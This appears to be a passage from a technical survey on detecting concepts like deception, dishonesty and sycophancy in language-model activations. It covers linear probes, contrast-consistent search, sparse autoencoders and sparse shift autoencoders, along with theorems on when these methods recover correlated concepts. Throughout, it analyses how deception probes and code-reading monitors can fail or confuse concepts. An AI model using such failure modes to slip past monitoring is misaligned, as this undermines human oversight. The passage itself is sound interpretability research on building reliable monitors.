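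Steering results usually favour the difference of means over logistic regression. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) shifted activations along candidate truth directions and measured how much this changed a model's verdict on whether a statement was true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident in false statements as it was in true ones. In Llama 2 13B, with directions learned from statements about cities, logistic regression scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77. The 70B model was an exception, with similar scores of 0.55 for logistic regression and 0.58 for the difference of means.

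The exception is a direction learned from data labelled for how probable a text was, with no truth labels. Its difference of means scored 0.70 on the causal test in the 13B model, although probes trained on the same data often classified truth badly. The paper suggests that it scored this high because truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 in the test statements. A direction for probable text could therefore almost have been mistaken for a direction for truth.

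The same work also reports the effects of adding discordant data. In plain statements such as "Beijing is in China", the true ones tend to pair closely associated names. Inserting "not" reverses that relation, so combining plain and negated statements makes association a weaker clue to truth. Probes trained on the combined set generalised better, mostly to other negated statements. For the 13B model, the combined set also raised the steering score for logistic regression from 0.13 to 0.33. A similar combination of "larger than" and "smaller than" statements improved classification but lowered the 13B steering scores, and the paper does not explain why.

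When a probe also relies on a correlated concept, using it to delete its target concept is riskier than using it to read that concept. One common deletion method removes the probe's direction from the activations, then trains a new probe and repeats. Kumar and colleagues prove that this also damages the correlated concept. In their experiments, the damage increased with the correlation until a classifier for the correlated concept did no better than chance.

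### A truth probe without truth labels

Labels for deception are expensive and sometimes wrong, and for questions that humans cannot answer there may be none. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposes to replace them with a consistency requirement, in a method called contrast-consistent search, or CCS. For each yes-or-no question, the researcher writes one text that answers yes, x⁺, and one that answers no, x⁻. The probe p gives each text a probability of being true, and training minimises

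[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term penalizes pairs of probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalizes assigning 0.5 to both. The hope was that few properties other than truth would meet both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that for every yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe that outputs that property minimizes the contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss. For a property h, such as whether the question mentions an animal, this probe has p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then [h − h]² = 0. The second term is also 0, because h is either 0 or 1 and so one of the two probabilities is 0. The probe therefore reaches the lowest possible loss while outputting h.

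A second theorem covers probes with intermediate probabilities. For any CCS probe and any set of yes-or-no answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has the same loss. It replaces each probability p with 1 − p on the questions where the first probe's answers differ from the desired ones. The proof uses a corrected version of the loss, because the original loss favours low probabilities over high ones.

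The theorems show that such probes exist among all functions of the text. They do not show that a linear probe can express each one, or that training would find it. What training finds depends on which property is most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by appending a distracting word, "Banana" or "Shed", at random to film reviews and applying CCS and two standard clustering methods to the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews fell to chance (50%). The clustering methods and a substantial share of the CCS runs instead separated banana from shed with 100% accuracy.

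In a more realistic version, the prompt included an opinion of the review from a character named Alice, and the methods recovered that opinion. With an instruction-tuned model, the result was equally clear only when the prompt emphatically repeated the opinion several times.

The added words and opinions were random, so they were uncorrelated with sentiment. With enough data, a labelled probe should not track a concept that is uncorrelated with the labelled one (r = 0), but CCS can track such a concept entirely. The CCS loss has no term specific to truth, so discordant examples alone can't make CCS track truth.

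One response is to remove the distracting concept before training the probe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups the activations into clusters and normalises within each, which removes the differences between clusters. If the clusters correspond to Alice's two opinions, for example, her opinion does not explain the variation left within each cluster. This works only when truth still varies within the clusters. If Alice were always right, normalising away her opinion would remove truth as well.

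### When the encoding is linear but no linear probe can read it

All the probes so far assumed that some set of weights could read the target if the training data were good enough. In superposition, that can fail. Take three concepts, at most one of them present at a time, stored in a single number as

y = z₁ + 2z₂ + 3z₃.

The encoding is linear and loses no information, since 1, 2 and 3 each identify a concept and 0 means none. But a linear probe on one number can only apply a threshold, and no threshold separates 2 from both 1 and 3. If the third concept never appears in the training data, a threshold at 1.5 detects the second concept perfectly on that data, but later mistakes the third concept for the second.

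With many dimensions, the probe's errors come from interference between concepts. Each active concept j adds zⱼ(w·aⱼ) to the output of a probe w, so w·aⱼ would need to be near zero for every concept except the probe's own. With more concepts than dimensions, these products cannot all be zero. A nonlinear decoder can identify which few concepts are present and subtract their contributions, which a probe with fixed weights cannot do.

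Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate the price of linear reading. Let m be the number of concepts and k the largest number active at once. Nonlinear recovery needs a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k), a classical result. Reading every concept linearly, for every possible combination of k active ones, takes at least a constant times

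(k²/log k) log(m/k).

Adding an offset and an increasing activation function to the probe doesn't help. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calculates that recovering a million concepts with 100 active takes about 920 dimensions if the recovery is nonlinear and about 20,000 if it is linear. A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

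These numbers come from the two formulas with the unknown constants set to one, so they indicate a scale and are not thresholds. The linear bound is also poorly supported at these values. Garg and colleagues' main theorem requires a permitted error above k^(3/2)√5/√m, which is 2.2 here, although concept values only run from −1 to 1. They state a second version, for yes-or-no concepts, that covers this case because it only requires k to be below √m, but its proof relies on a lemma that requires roughly m > 4k³, or four million concepts here. The quadratic growth in k is sound for sparser examples, and Shi and colleagues restrict it to cases where k grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of concepts.

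The bound also covers the worst combination of concepts, which may never occur. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that for randomly chosen directions and one fixed set of active concepts, a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is enough with high probability. The constants still matter, because for a million concepts, 100 active, an error of at most 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula requires about 15,000 dimensions even without noise.

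Both results concern reading all the concepts at once, whereas a lie detector reads only one. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions and 100 active concepts, the interference on any one reading has a standard deviation of about 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 would then give a false positive for a given absent concept in about 0.07% of examples. That rate would produce nearly 700 false positives per activation across a million concepts, but it might be tolerable for a single deception probe. A model could also represent deception along a direction with unusually little interference. The bound therefore doesn't show that a linear probe can't read deception.

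Co-occurrence weakens this reassurance because correlated interference may not cancel as random interference mostly does. If the dishonesty direction had a cosine of 0.05 with each of 100 other active concepts, those concepts would together add 5 to a reading along a₁, while dishonesty would add 1. A probe with different weights might cancel that sum, but training would favour those weights only if the data included the 100 concepts in honest answers.

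## When sparse dictionaries provably recover correlated concepts

A labelled probe can use discordant examples because the labels identify them. A method without labels has only the activations, and infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct those equally well. To choose one, it needs an assumption about how concepts occur. Classical methods assume that concepts are unrelated, which is wrong for pairs like dishonesty and disobedience. Sparse dictionary learning assumes instead that few concepts are present at once, which can hold even when those concepts are correlated.

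### Methods that need independence

*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof et al., 2022) gives conditions under which two classical methods recover concepts from a network's activations. Both results assume that there are exactly as many concepts as dimensions and that the matrix A in y = Az is invertible.

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for perpendicular directions along which the readings are uncorrelated. It recovers each concept, up to order and sign, under three conditions:

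- The concepts are uncorrelated.
- Their variances are nonzero and all different.
- The model encodes them along perpendicular directions of length one.

If two concepts are correlated, the readings along their true directions are correlated too, so PCA can't return those directions. With equal variances and enough data, it returns the sum and difference of the two directions for any positive correlation, even 0.01. The same dictionary mixed dishonesty with disobedience in the opening example. Unequal variances reduce the error but don't remove it. If the first concept has twice the variance of the second and their correlation is 0.5, the first PCA direction is 27 degrees away from a₁.

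Independent component analysis (ICA) does not require perpendicular directions, but it has stricter conditions for the concepts. They must be statistically independent, meaning the value of one gives no information about the value of another, and at most one may be normally distributed. The second condition is needed because independent normal variables with equal variances look the same after any rotation.

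No invertible linear mixture of two correlated on/off concepts gives independent readings, so ICA has no correct solution for them. For example, the sum and difference of dishonesty and disobedience are uncorrelated when the two concepts are equally common, but they are not independent, because a sum of 0 or 2 forces the difference to be 0. An ICA program will still output two directions, without warning that ICA's identifiability theorem doesn't apply.

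Leemann and colleagues give an example from image recognition. Photographs of jack-o'-lanterns usually have dark backgrounds, and a standard classifier mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. They also propose two methods for dependent concepts, both of which use extra structure in how concepts change an image.

### How sparsity replaces independence

Suppose that at most k concepts are present in any example. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that this can be enough to identify every concept up to permutation and scaling, even with more concepts than dimensions. The dictionary A has to satisfy what they call the spark condition:

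if Az = Az′ and both z and z′ have at most k nonzero entries, then z = z′.

In other words, no two different sparse codes may produce the same activation. Equivalently, any 2k of the concept directions must be linearly independent.

The case k = 2 shows how the proof works. If the strengths of concepts 1 and 2 vary, the activations from examples containing only those concepts fill out the plane through a₁ and a₂. Suppose another dictionary also reconstructs each of these activations from two atoms. It has finitely many pairs of atoms, so with enough examples, some pair must reconstruct two linearly independent activations and therefore span the same plane. The same holds for the plane through a₁ and a₃. The two planes meet only along the line through a₁, so the other dictionary must have an atom on that line. Repeating the argument for every concept shows that the two dictionaries are the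 same, apart from the order, sign and size of their atoms.

This argument doesn't require the concepts to be uncorrelated. Concepts 1 and 2 may occur together a thousand times as often as concepts 1 and 3, as long as both pairs occur often enough to fill their planes. But if concept 1 never occurs without concept 2, every set of activations that contains a₁ also contains a₂, and no intersection isolates a₁.

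The theorem requires a lot of data because every possible support must appear. With ten concepts and two active at a time, there are 45 supports, and three examples of each (135 in total) are enough when the strengths are random. An SAE with 4,096 atoms and 40 active has more than 10⁹⁶ possible supports. Hillar and Sommer leave open how far the requirement can be relaxed, but note that experiments succeed with less data. They also assume exact reconstruction and do not show that any training procedure will find the unique solution.

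*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) relaxes another assumption, that the number of concepts is known in advance. It proves that the smallest set of concepts that explains the data can be identified, again provided that each example contains only a few of them.

### Dictionaries that preserve length

The spark condition is fragile when reconstruction is only approximate, because two very different codes might produce nearly identical activations. Most later results use a stronger requirement, the *restricted isometry property*. A dictionary D with atoms of length one has this property at level δ if

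(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse code z, where ‖z‖ is the length of z. In plain words, turning a sparse code into an activation roughly preserves its length. The difference between two codes with k active atoms each has at most 2k nonzero entries. If the property holds for codes that sparse, different codes must give activations that are some distance apart.

For a dictionary of two atoms with a cosine of 0.9, δ is 0.9, and an error in the activation can grow by a factor of up to 1/√(1 − 0.9), or about 3.2, in the code. Prieto and colleagues found that training can push the directions of co-occurring concepts together, so the concepts that most need separating may also be the ones for which this condition is weakest.

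### When merging two concepts is cheaper

Sparsity doesn't always favour the true dictionary. Suppose concepts 1 and 2 have directions u and v. Concept 1 occurs alone with probability a, concept 2 alone with probability b, and both together with probability c. An alternative dictionary contains u and the merged atom u + v instead of v. If coefficients may be negative, it can represent concept 2 alone as (u + v) − u.

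The table shows the number of active atoms in each case. "On/off" means a concept is either absent or present at strength 1. "Varying" means the two strengths vary continuously and independently.

| Concepts present | Probability | True dictionary {u, v} | Merged {u, u + v}, on/off | Merged {u, u + v}, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only concept 1 | a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only concept 2 | b | 1 | 2 | 2 |
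| Both | c | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average** | | a + b + 2c | a + 2b + c | a + 2b + 2c |

With on/off concepts, the merged dictionary is sparser whenever b is less than c, meaning that more than half of the examples with concept 2 also contain concept 1. If each concept is present in half of the examples, any positive correlation is enough. If each is present in 1% of examples, the correlation has to exceed about 0.49. In the opening case at r = 0.9, the true dictionary uses 1.0 atoms per answer on average and the merged one uses 0.55. A method that perfectly minimised the number of active atoms would therefore select the wrong dictionary, and more data of the same kind would not correct this.

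Merging no longer saves an atom when the concepts vary in strength. An example with strengths 0.8 and 0.5 uses two atoms in either dictionary, since it is 0.8u + 0.5v in the true one and 0.5(u + v) + 0.3u in the merged one. On/off concepts that occur together always give the same point, u + v, while varying strengths fill out the plane, as the uniqueness proof requires. Theorems of this kind therefore assume both varied supports and continuous magnitudes.

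The true dictionary's average is now better by exactly b, the share of examples in which concept 2 occurs alone, so the two dictionaries tie if b is zero. At r = 0.9 the averages are 1.0 and 1.025, and the whole difference comes from the 2.5% of answers that are disobedient but honest.

Real training weakens even this small advantage in two ways. First, an SAE only has to reconstruct activations approximately. If the strengths vary by only 5% either way and u and v are perpendicular, a single merged atom reconstructs the examples that contain both concepts with an error of about 0.04% of their squared length, so an SAE would lose almost no accuracy by ignoring the variation.

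The other is the penalty. Many SAEs penalise the sum of the absolute coefficients (an L1 penalty) because a count of active atoms is hard to optimise. Suppose that u and v are perpendicular, all atoms have length one, and the strengths vary uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5. When both concepts are present, the penalty averages 2 in the true dictionary and about 1.75 in the merged one. Merging lowers the total penalty if b is below 0.18c, which holds at r = 0.9, where b is 0.05c. If the strengths range from 0 to 1 instead, the true dictionary has the lower penalty. So under an L1 penalty, continuous magnitudes protect the true dictionary only if they vary widely.

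Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) illustrate the same trade-off with an everyday example in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might save effort by coining the word "sidewalktree", but describing a tree on its own would then require a second word meaning "no sidewalk". Most SAEs allow only nonnegative coefficients, so they would similarly need an extra atom to subtract the missing concept, or would have some error. The failures in trained SAEs known as hedging and absorption are of this general kind.

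### Conditions that a trained SAE can be checked against

Nobody can test the restricted isometry property over 10⁹⁶ supports. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* therefore considers a version limited to the supports observed in the data. Its result compares two SAEs with each other, consistent with the paper's definition of identifiability as agreement between independent trainings.

An impossibility theorem shows that two runs can learn exactly the same dictionary and still produce different codes. For example, four atoms might lie in one plane, with two along the axes and two between them. The point (1, 1) could then be written as the sum of the two axis atoms or as 0.75 times the sum of the other two. Both codes use two atoms and have zero error. The theorem constructs a dictionary with this flaw, where for any continuous encoder there is another equally accurate encoder that activates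 different atoms on some inputs. The construction is extreme, since all of its atoms lie in a space of only k dimensions, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often trained SAEs have this problem.

The positive result, Theorem 3.6 in the paper, rests on four main conditions:

- **Approximate isometry.** The length condition above holds on the combined supports of any two observed examples.
- **Rich supports.** Every atom is the only one shared by some pair of observed supports.
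- **Diverse magnitudes.** Within each support, the coefficients fill a region of positive volume.
- **Low error.** Both SAEs reconstruct every activation to within a small ε.

Under these conditions, the two SAEs have nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign, and the remaining difference goes to zero as ε does. The proof, like Hillar and Sommer's, first matches the subspaces and then intersects them to isolate single atoms.

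The third condition corrects an earlier version, which required only one sufficiently diverse batch of examples per support. While formalising the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, the researchers found that this requirement was too weak.

The formal richness condition is stricter than the paper's summary of it, which bans only pairs of atoms that always occur together. Suppose every deceptive reply is also disobedient, while many disobedient replies are honest. The two concepts don't always occur together, but the condition still fails because any two supports that share the deception atom also share the disobedience atom, so deception is never their only overlap.

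All four conditions concern the codes the SAEs learn, so two runs that both learn a merged atom can satisfy them and agree perfectly. The theorem would guarantee recovery of the true concepts only if the true dictionary also met the conditions, with the same number of atoms and the same sparsity. The true dictionary could then replace the second SAE, and the first would have to match it. Nobody can check whether the true dictionary meets these requirements for a language model, so even if two runs agree perfectly, both may have found the wrong dictionary.

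SAEs are also far from meeting the error condition. With 40 active atoms and the overlap the researchers measured on Pythia-160M, a small language model, the formula requires ε to be below about 0.004 for activations of length one, even with the most favourable values of the unknown constants. A standard SAE had a mean squared error of 0.166, which is a typical error of 0.41, about a hundred times too large. The theorem shows which properties of the data and dictionary matter, but it doesn't guarantee recovery for any SAE trained on real activations.

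### What happened when researchers applied the theory

The same paper tests four designs, each with 4,096 atoms and 40 active at a time. The baseline is a TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest positive coefficients and sets the rest to zero. The second design also allows negative coefficients, the third adds a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards isometry, and the fourth adds an encoder that refines the code over five steps.

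To measure agreement between two runs, the researchers matched their atoms and divided the number active in both by the number active in either. A score of 1 means the two runs always activated the same atoms. The synthetic results below are for randomly chosen directions.

| Design | Synthetic error | Synthetic agreement | Pythia error | Pythia agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.40 |
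| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.177 | 0.63 |
| With isometry penalty | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.179 | 0.53 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.38 |

An agreement of 0.40 means that about 23 of the 40 active atoms in one run had a matching active atom in the other. On synthetic data, the full set of changes made the runs almost identical. On real activations from Pythia, the same design had the lowest reconstruction error but also the lowest agreement. The isometry penalty brought the dictionary closer to meeting the theorem's condition, but agreement fell from 0.63 to 0.53. The paper attributes the remaining instability mostly to optimisation.

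The synthetic success is weak evidence about correlated concepts, because the researchers drew the coefficients independently and then kept the 40 largest, so no pair of concepts occurred together more often than chance. The full design still reached an agreement of 0.87 on a second synthetic dataset with clustered directions, which made the concepts more similar geometrically but left their co-occurrence at chance. Training on either dataset therefore created no incentive for an SAE to merge two concepts.

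### Dictionaries that are too small

The uniqueness results so far assume that the dictionary has the right number of atoms, but real SAEs almost certainly have fewer atoms than the model has concepts. Peng and colleagues study dictionaries that are too small. They first prove a stronger form of uniqueness. If every combination of K concepts occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, then any smaller dictionary that still reconstructs everything exactly must use at least 2K atoms on some inputs. Here too, merging concepts saves atoms in the dictionary but makes descriptions longer.

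Their main theorem allows approximate reconstruction. It requires that whenever one concept is present, any other is absent at least some fixed fraction ρ of the time. For dishonesty and disobedience at r = 0.9, that fraction is 5%. If the strengths also vary continuously and the SAE uses the right number of active atoms, an SAE of size m recovers every concept whose frequency exceeds

C × (the summed frequencies of all concepts beyond the m most common).

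The constant C does not depend on the size of the dictionary. The theorem does not give its value, so it can't be used to determine whether 5% is enough in a given case.

The guarantee is hard to meet for rare concepts. If deception occurs in 1 of 10,000 examples, the guarantee covers it only if the frequencies of all the concepts the dictionary has no room for sum to less than 1/(10,000C). When concept frequencies follow a power law with exponent 2, the guaranteed number of recovered concepts grows only with the square root of m. In the paper's simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of concepts than is guaranteed.

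Peng and colleagues also treat the one-way case that breaks the richness condition, in which a "child" concept never occurs without its "parent". Let concept 2 be the child. For any number λ,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁).

When λ is zero or positive, the right-hand side is a valid nonnegative code, and its atoms are active on exactly the same examples as the true concepts. The data therefore determine when the child is present but not its direction. The theorem shows that a large enough SAE recovers when the parent and the child are each present, at least if each parent has two children that never occur together. For example, if every request for help with a weapon counts as a harmful request, an atom could detect weapon requests accurately and still be wrong for steering, because pushing along a₂ − λa₁ also lowers the harm reading.

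The theory was tested by training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on two models that turn texts into vectors for search. About 70% of the atoms in the 4,096-atom SAEs had a close match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26 to 59% of their atoms, while PCA shared at most 15% of its directions across datasets.

Small dictionaries mixed correlated concepts. One atom in an SAE of size 4,096 responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest SAE had separate atoms for these.

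Parent concepts could disappear and return as the dictionary grew. With 512 atoms, the best atom for "begins with a" caught 96% of the words beginning with "ab". With 2,048 atoms it caught 24%, because a more specific atom had taken over most of them, and with 131,072 it caught 95%. The dip vanished when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use more active atoms, which suggests that excessive sparsity caused most of it. The results are encouraging for correlated concepts, but the tests covered spelling, geography and biological species in search models, not a concept like deception in a chat model.

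### How often training runs agree

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) retrained SAEs on the same activations, changing only the random starting point. They counted an atom as shared if its encoder weights and its direction both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of a single atom in the other run. In SAEs with 131,000 atoms, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of atoms were shared. In smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and across nine runs about 35% of the atoms appeared in only one. Many of those had clear, accurate descriptions, so a convincing description is no sign that a second run would find the same atom.

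Whether a dictionary counts as stable depends on the measure. Song and colleagues (2025) argue that TopK dictionaries are stable, based on cosine similarity between matched atoms. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports an average cosine of 0.81 for its TopK runs on Pythia, but the active atoms in those runs had an agreement of only 0.40, and a monitor that reads codes depends on that agreement.

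In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found two distinct groups of atoms. About 52% reappeared in nearly every run, and 10% in almost none. The unstable atoms were active less often and contributed less to reconstruction. Their share fell with more training but levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

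The individual unstable atoms differed from run to run, but together they spanned much the same part of activation space. To show how this could arise, Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data with 100 concepts in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the concepts confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. The 20 in the plane violate the spark condition, since any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, and an atom for one of them reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. Each run recovered the plane but with different atoms, so these 20 concepts were recovered only as a group, up to a linear map. The researchers do not claim that every unstable atom in a real model arises this way.

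Stability also distinguishes trained models from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable atoms fell sharply, although automatically generated descriptions of the atoms could still score well.

Both groups found that SAEs with an L1 penalty are more stable than TopK SAEs. In the GPT-2 experiments, which compared the two at a similar number of active atoms, 81% of the L1 SAEs' atoms were stable and 0.3% were unstable, but the L1 SAEs explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. This evidence alone does not justify choosing an L1 SAE for correlated concepts. The merging calculation shows that an L1 penalty can favour the merged dictionary, and stability would also be high if the penalty led every run to the same merged atoms.

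### Assumptions built into the encoder

Repeated runs of one SAE design share that design's assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) identifies these assumptions for three common SAEs. In each, the encoder computes a linear score for every atom and then applies a rule to the scores. A ReLU encoder sets negative scores to zero, a JumpReLU encoder sets scores below a learned threshold to zero, and a TopK encoder keeps the k largest. The rule determines where in activation space an atom can be active.

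For ReLU and JumpReLU, that region is one side of a flat boundary, so an atom can match a concept only if a linear probe could separate that concept from the others. This rules out the second concept in the earlier example, y = z₁ + 2z₂ + 3z₃.

In a TopK SAE, whether an atom is active depends on the other atoms' scores, so the region where it is active can be more complex. If the scores are y − 0.5, 2y − 2 and 3y − 4.5 and only the largest positive score is kept, the first atom is active at y = 1, the second at y = 2 and the third at y = 3. But TopK uses the same k for every activation, which Hindupur and colleagues conclude assumes that every concept occupies the same number of dimensions. Real concepts vary in dimension. Days of the week need two dimensions for their circle, and they cite evidence that safety-relevant concepts can have several axes, such as refusal, hypothetical narrative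 and role-play.

They tested these predictions on synthetic data and real activations, and report that SAEs systematically missed concepts that did not fit their assumptions. A new design, SpaDE, which allows for curved boundaries and differing dimensions, found some concepts that the other SAEs missed. If a particular SAE has no atom for deception, the cause may therefore be a mismatch between the encoder and the shape of the concept. Retraining from another random start would not reveal this, because the new SAE would miss the concept too.

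## What paired inputs and other extra structure add

An SAE trains on one activation at a time, and sparsity alone may favour a dictionary that merges correlated concepts. Joshi and colleagues instead train on the difference between the activations of two texts, which removes whatever the texts have in common. Their method, the *sparse shift autoencoder* (SSAE), requires neither concept labels nor knowledge of which concepts differ between the texts. Other researchers have replaced the assumption that concepts are independent with assumptions about how concepts affect the input, how the data were selected, or which combinations of concepts are possible.

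### Training on differences

Take two replies to the same customer, with activations y and y′ and concept values z and z′. If the encoding is linear,

y′ − y = A(z′ − z).

Every concept with the same value in both replies cancels in the difference. If the second reply is more deceptive and more flattering but keeps the same topic and tone, only the columns of A for deception and flattery contribute. Let V be the set of concepts that change in at least one pair in the dataset.

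The SSAE's encoder turns each difference into one number per concept in V, and its decoder reconstructs the difference from those numbers. Both are linear apart from an added constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping the average number of nonzero entries at or below a limit β. In practice, the limit applies to the sum of the entries' absolute values instead.

The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

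1. The model encodes concepts linearly.
2. The directions of the concepts in V are linearly independent. V therefore can't contain more concepts than the activation has dimensions. The model may encode any number of other concepts, as long as they never change within a pair.
3. The changes span the whole space of V, which means that no linear relation between them holds in every pair.
4. The changes are sufficiently diverse, both in which concepts change and in how much.

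The last assumption has two parts. Write S for the set of concepts that change in a given pair. *Sufficient support variability* requires that

for every concept k in V, the sets S that leave out k together contain every other concept in V.

So for any two concepts j and k, some pairs must change j but not k, and others must change k but not j. It doesn't matter how rare those pairs are. Among pairs that change the same concepts, the sizes of the changes must also follow a continuous distribution that doesn't collapse onto a line or a few points.

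The paper's first proposition is that, under assumptions 1 to 3 alone, any SSAE that reconstructs the differences perfectly recovers the concepts in V up to a linear map, even without the sparsity limit. The second is that if assumption 4 also holds and β is set to the true average number of changed concepts, every optimal SSAE recovers the concepts up to permutation and scaling.

The proof adapts an argument by Lachapelle and colleagues. By the first proposition, each entry of the code is a mixture of the true changes. For example, an entry might equal 0.7 times the change in deception plus 0.6 times the change in harm. Because the sizes of the changes are continuous, the two terms almost never cancel, so this entry is nonzero whenever either concept changes. An entry for deception alone is nonzero only when deception changes. Support variability guarantees some pairs in which harm changes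 and deception doesn't, so the mixture is nonzero more often. Because the mixing matrix is invertible, each entry can be matched with a different concept that it contains, and each entry is nonzero at least as often as its matched concept changes. The sum of these frequencies over all entries stays within β only if no entry contains any other concept.

### A test on deception, sycophancy and harm

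Two hypothetical collections of paired replies, A and B, differ in which concepts change within each pair. In A, deception and sycophancy change in some pairs, sycophancy and harm change in others, and deception and harm change in the rest. In B, only sycophancy changes in some pairs, deception and harm change in others, and all three change in the rest. For each concept, the table lists the other concepts that change in at least some of the pairs where that concept stays fixed.

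| Concept left fixed | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Sycophancy, harm | Sycophancy |
| Sycophancy | Deception, harm | Deception, harm |
| Harm | Deception, sycophancy | Sycophancy |

Collection A satisfies support variability, although none of its pairs isolates a single concept. Collection B fails it because deception and harm always change together. An entry that mixes the two is nonzero in exactly the same pairs as an entry for deception alone, so the sparsity limit can't exclude the mixed entry. Applying the proof to each entry separately shows that collection B still identifies sycophancy individually, but deception and harm only as a group.

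If collection B also includes pairs that change only harm, the SSAE must have an entry for deception alone, but its entry for harm may still include some deception. As with Peng and colleagues' parent and child concepts, the SSAE could then detect changes in deception correctly while its deception direction still involved harm.

### Pairing cannot supply the missing examples

Joshi and colleagues suggest that pairs are easy to obtain, since any two texts from a dataset can form one. But random pairing doesn't remove a correlation. Suppose deception and harm each occur in half of the texts, with a correlation of 0.9. Only deception changes in 4.75% of random pairs, and only harm changes in another 4.75%. Both change in about 45%. The changes still have a correlation of 0.9, because subtracting one random text from another doubles both the variances and the covariance. If the correlation were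 1, no pair would change one without the other.

Random pairing also makes assumption 2 harder to meet. Two unrelated texts differ in topic, names, grammar and much else, so V may contain more concepts than the activation has dimensions. The assumptions are much easier to meet when someone writes the second text to change a few concepts and keep the rest fixed, but this reduces the promised savings in labour.

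Concepts that are either present or absent cause a different problem. They can change only by −1, 0 or 1, and Joshi and colleagues give a distribution on finitely many points as an example that fails assumption 4. For the random pairs above, the true code has 1.00 nonzero entries on average. A code with one entry for the change in deception and another for the change in harm minus the change in deception averages only 0.60. The SSAE could therefore learn this mixture and stay well within the limit, even though every possible combination of changes occurs.

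### What the experiments tested

Joshi and colleagues began with synthetic data containing 3, 4 or 10 concepts, of which at most 2, 3 or 7, respectively, changed in a pair. They measured recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches each concept with a different learned entry and averages the absolute correlations. The SSAE scored at least 0.993 in all three settings, while an affine baseline scored between 0.77 and 0.87.

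For language models, the researchers used final-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. They built datasets of 100 to 200 word pairs each, with the words in a pair differing in gender or language, and added existing datasets on truthfulness, sycophancy, refusal and biographies. They compared the SSAE with published SAEs (GemmaScope, in Gemma's case), three SAE designs trained from scratch and a linear probe with access to the labels. The table gives the MCC for Gemma.

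| What the pairs vary | SSAE | GemmaScope | SAEs trained from scratch | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.88 |
| Gender, language or both | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.86 |
| French or German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.50–0.55 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71–0.73 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.52–0.60 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.90 |
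| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.57–0.78 | 0.97 |

The paper presents the French-or-German dataset, where the SSAE has its largest lead, as its test of correlated concepts. But each pair changes either English to French or English to German, never both. The two changes are dependent, but in the opposite way from deception and harm changing together. In the gender-and-language dataset, a third of the pairs change only gender, a third only language and a third both, so the two changes have a correlation of −0.5. The datasets built to contain two concepts therefore do not test concepts that usually change together.

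The results for safety-relevant concepts are weaker. On sycophancy, the SSAE beat the other unlabelled methods in Gemma but scored far below the probe. In Pythia it scored 0.43, the lowest of all the methods, compared with 0.49 for the published SAE and 0.98 for the probe. The truthfulness dataset varies only one concept, so it can't show whether the method separates truth from other concepts.

These experiments also depart from the theorem by giving the encoder as many outputs as the activation has dimensions. In a separate comparison on the word pairs, the MCC was 0.99 when the number of outputs equalled the number of varying concepts, but 0.70 to 0.76 when the encoder was larger. Steering was nevertheless more accurate with the larger encoder, so a higher MCC does not always mean better steering.

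The researchers measured steering by comparing each learned direction with the actual difference between held-out texts that varied in one concept. The SSAE's directions were generally closer to this difference than those of the other methods. Its English-to-French direction, learned from words for professions, also worked on words for household objects, where the SAEs did no better than simple baselines.

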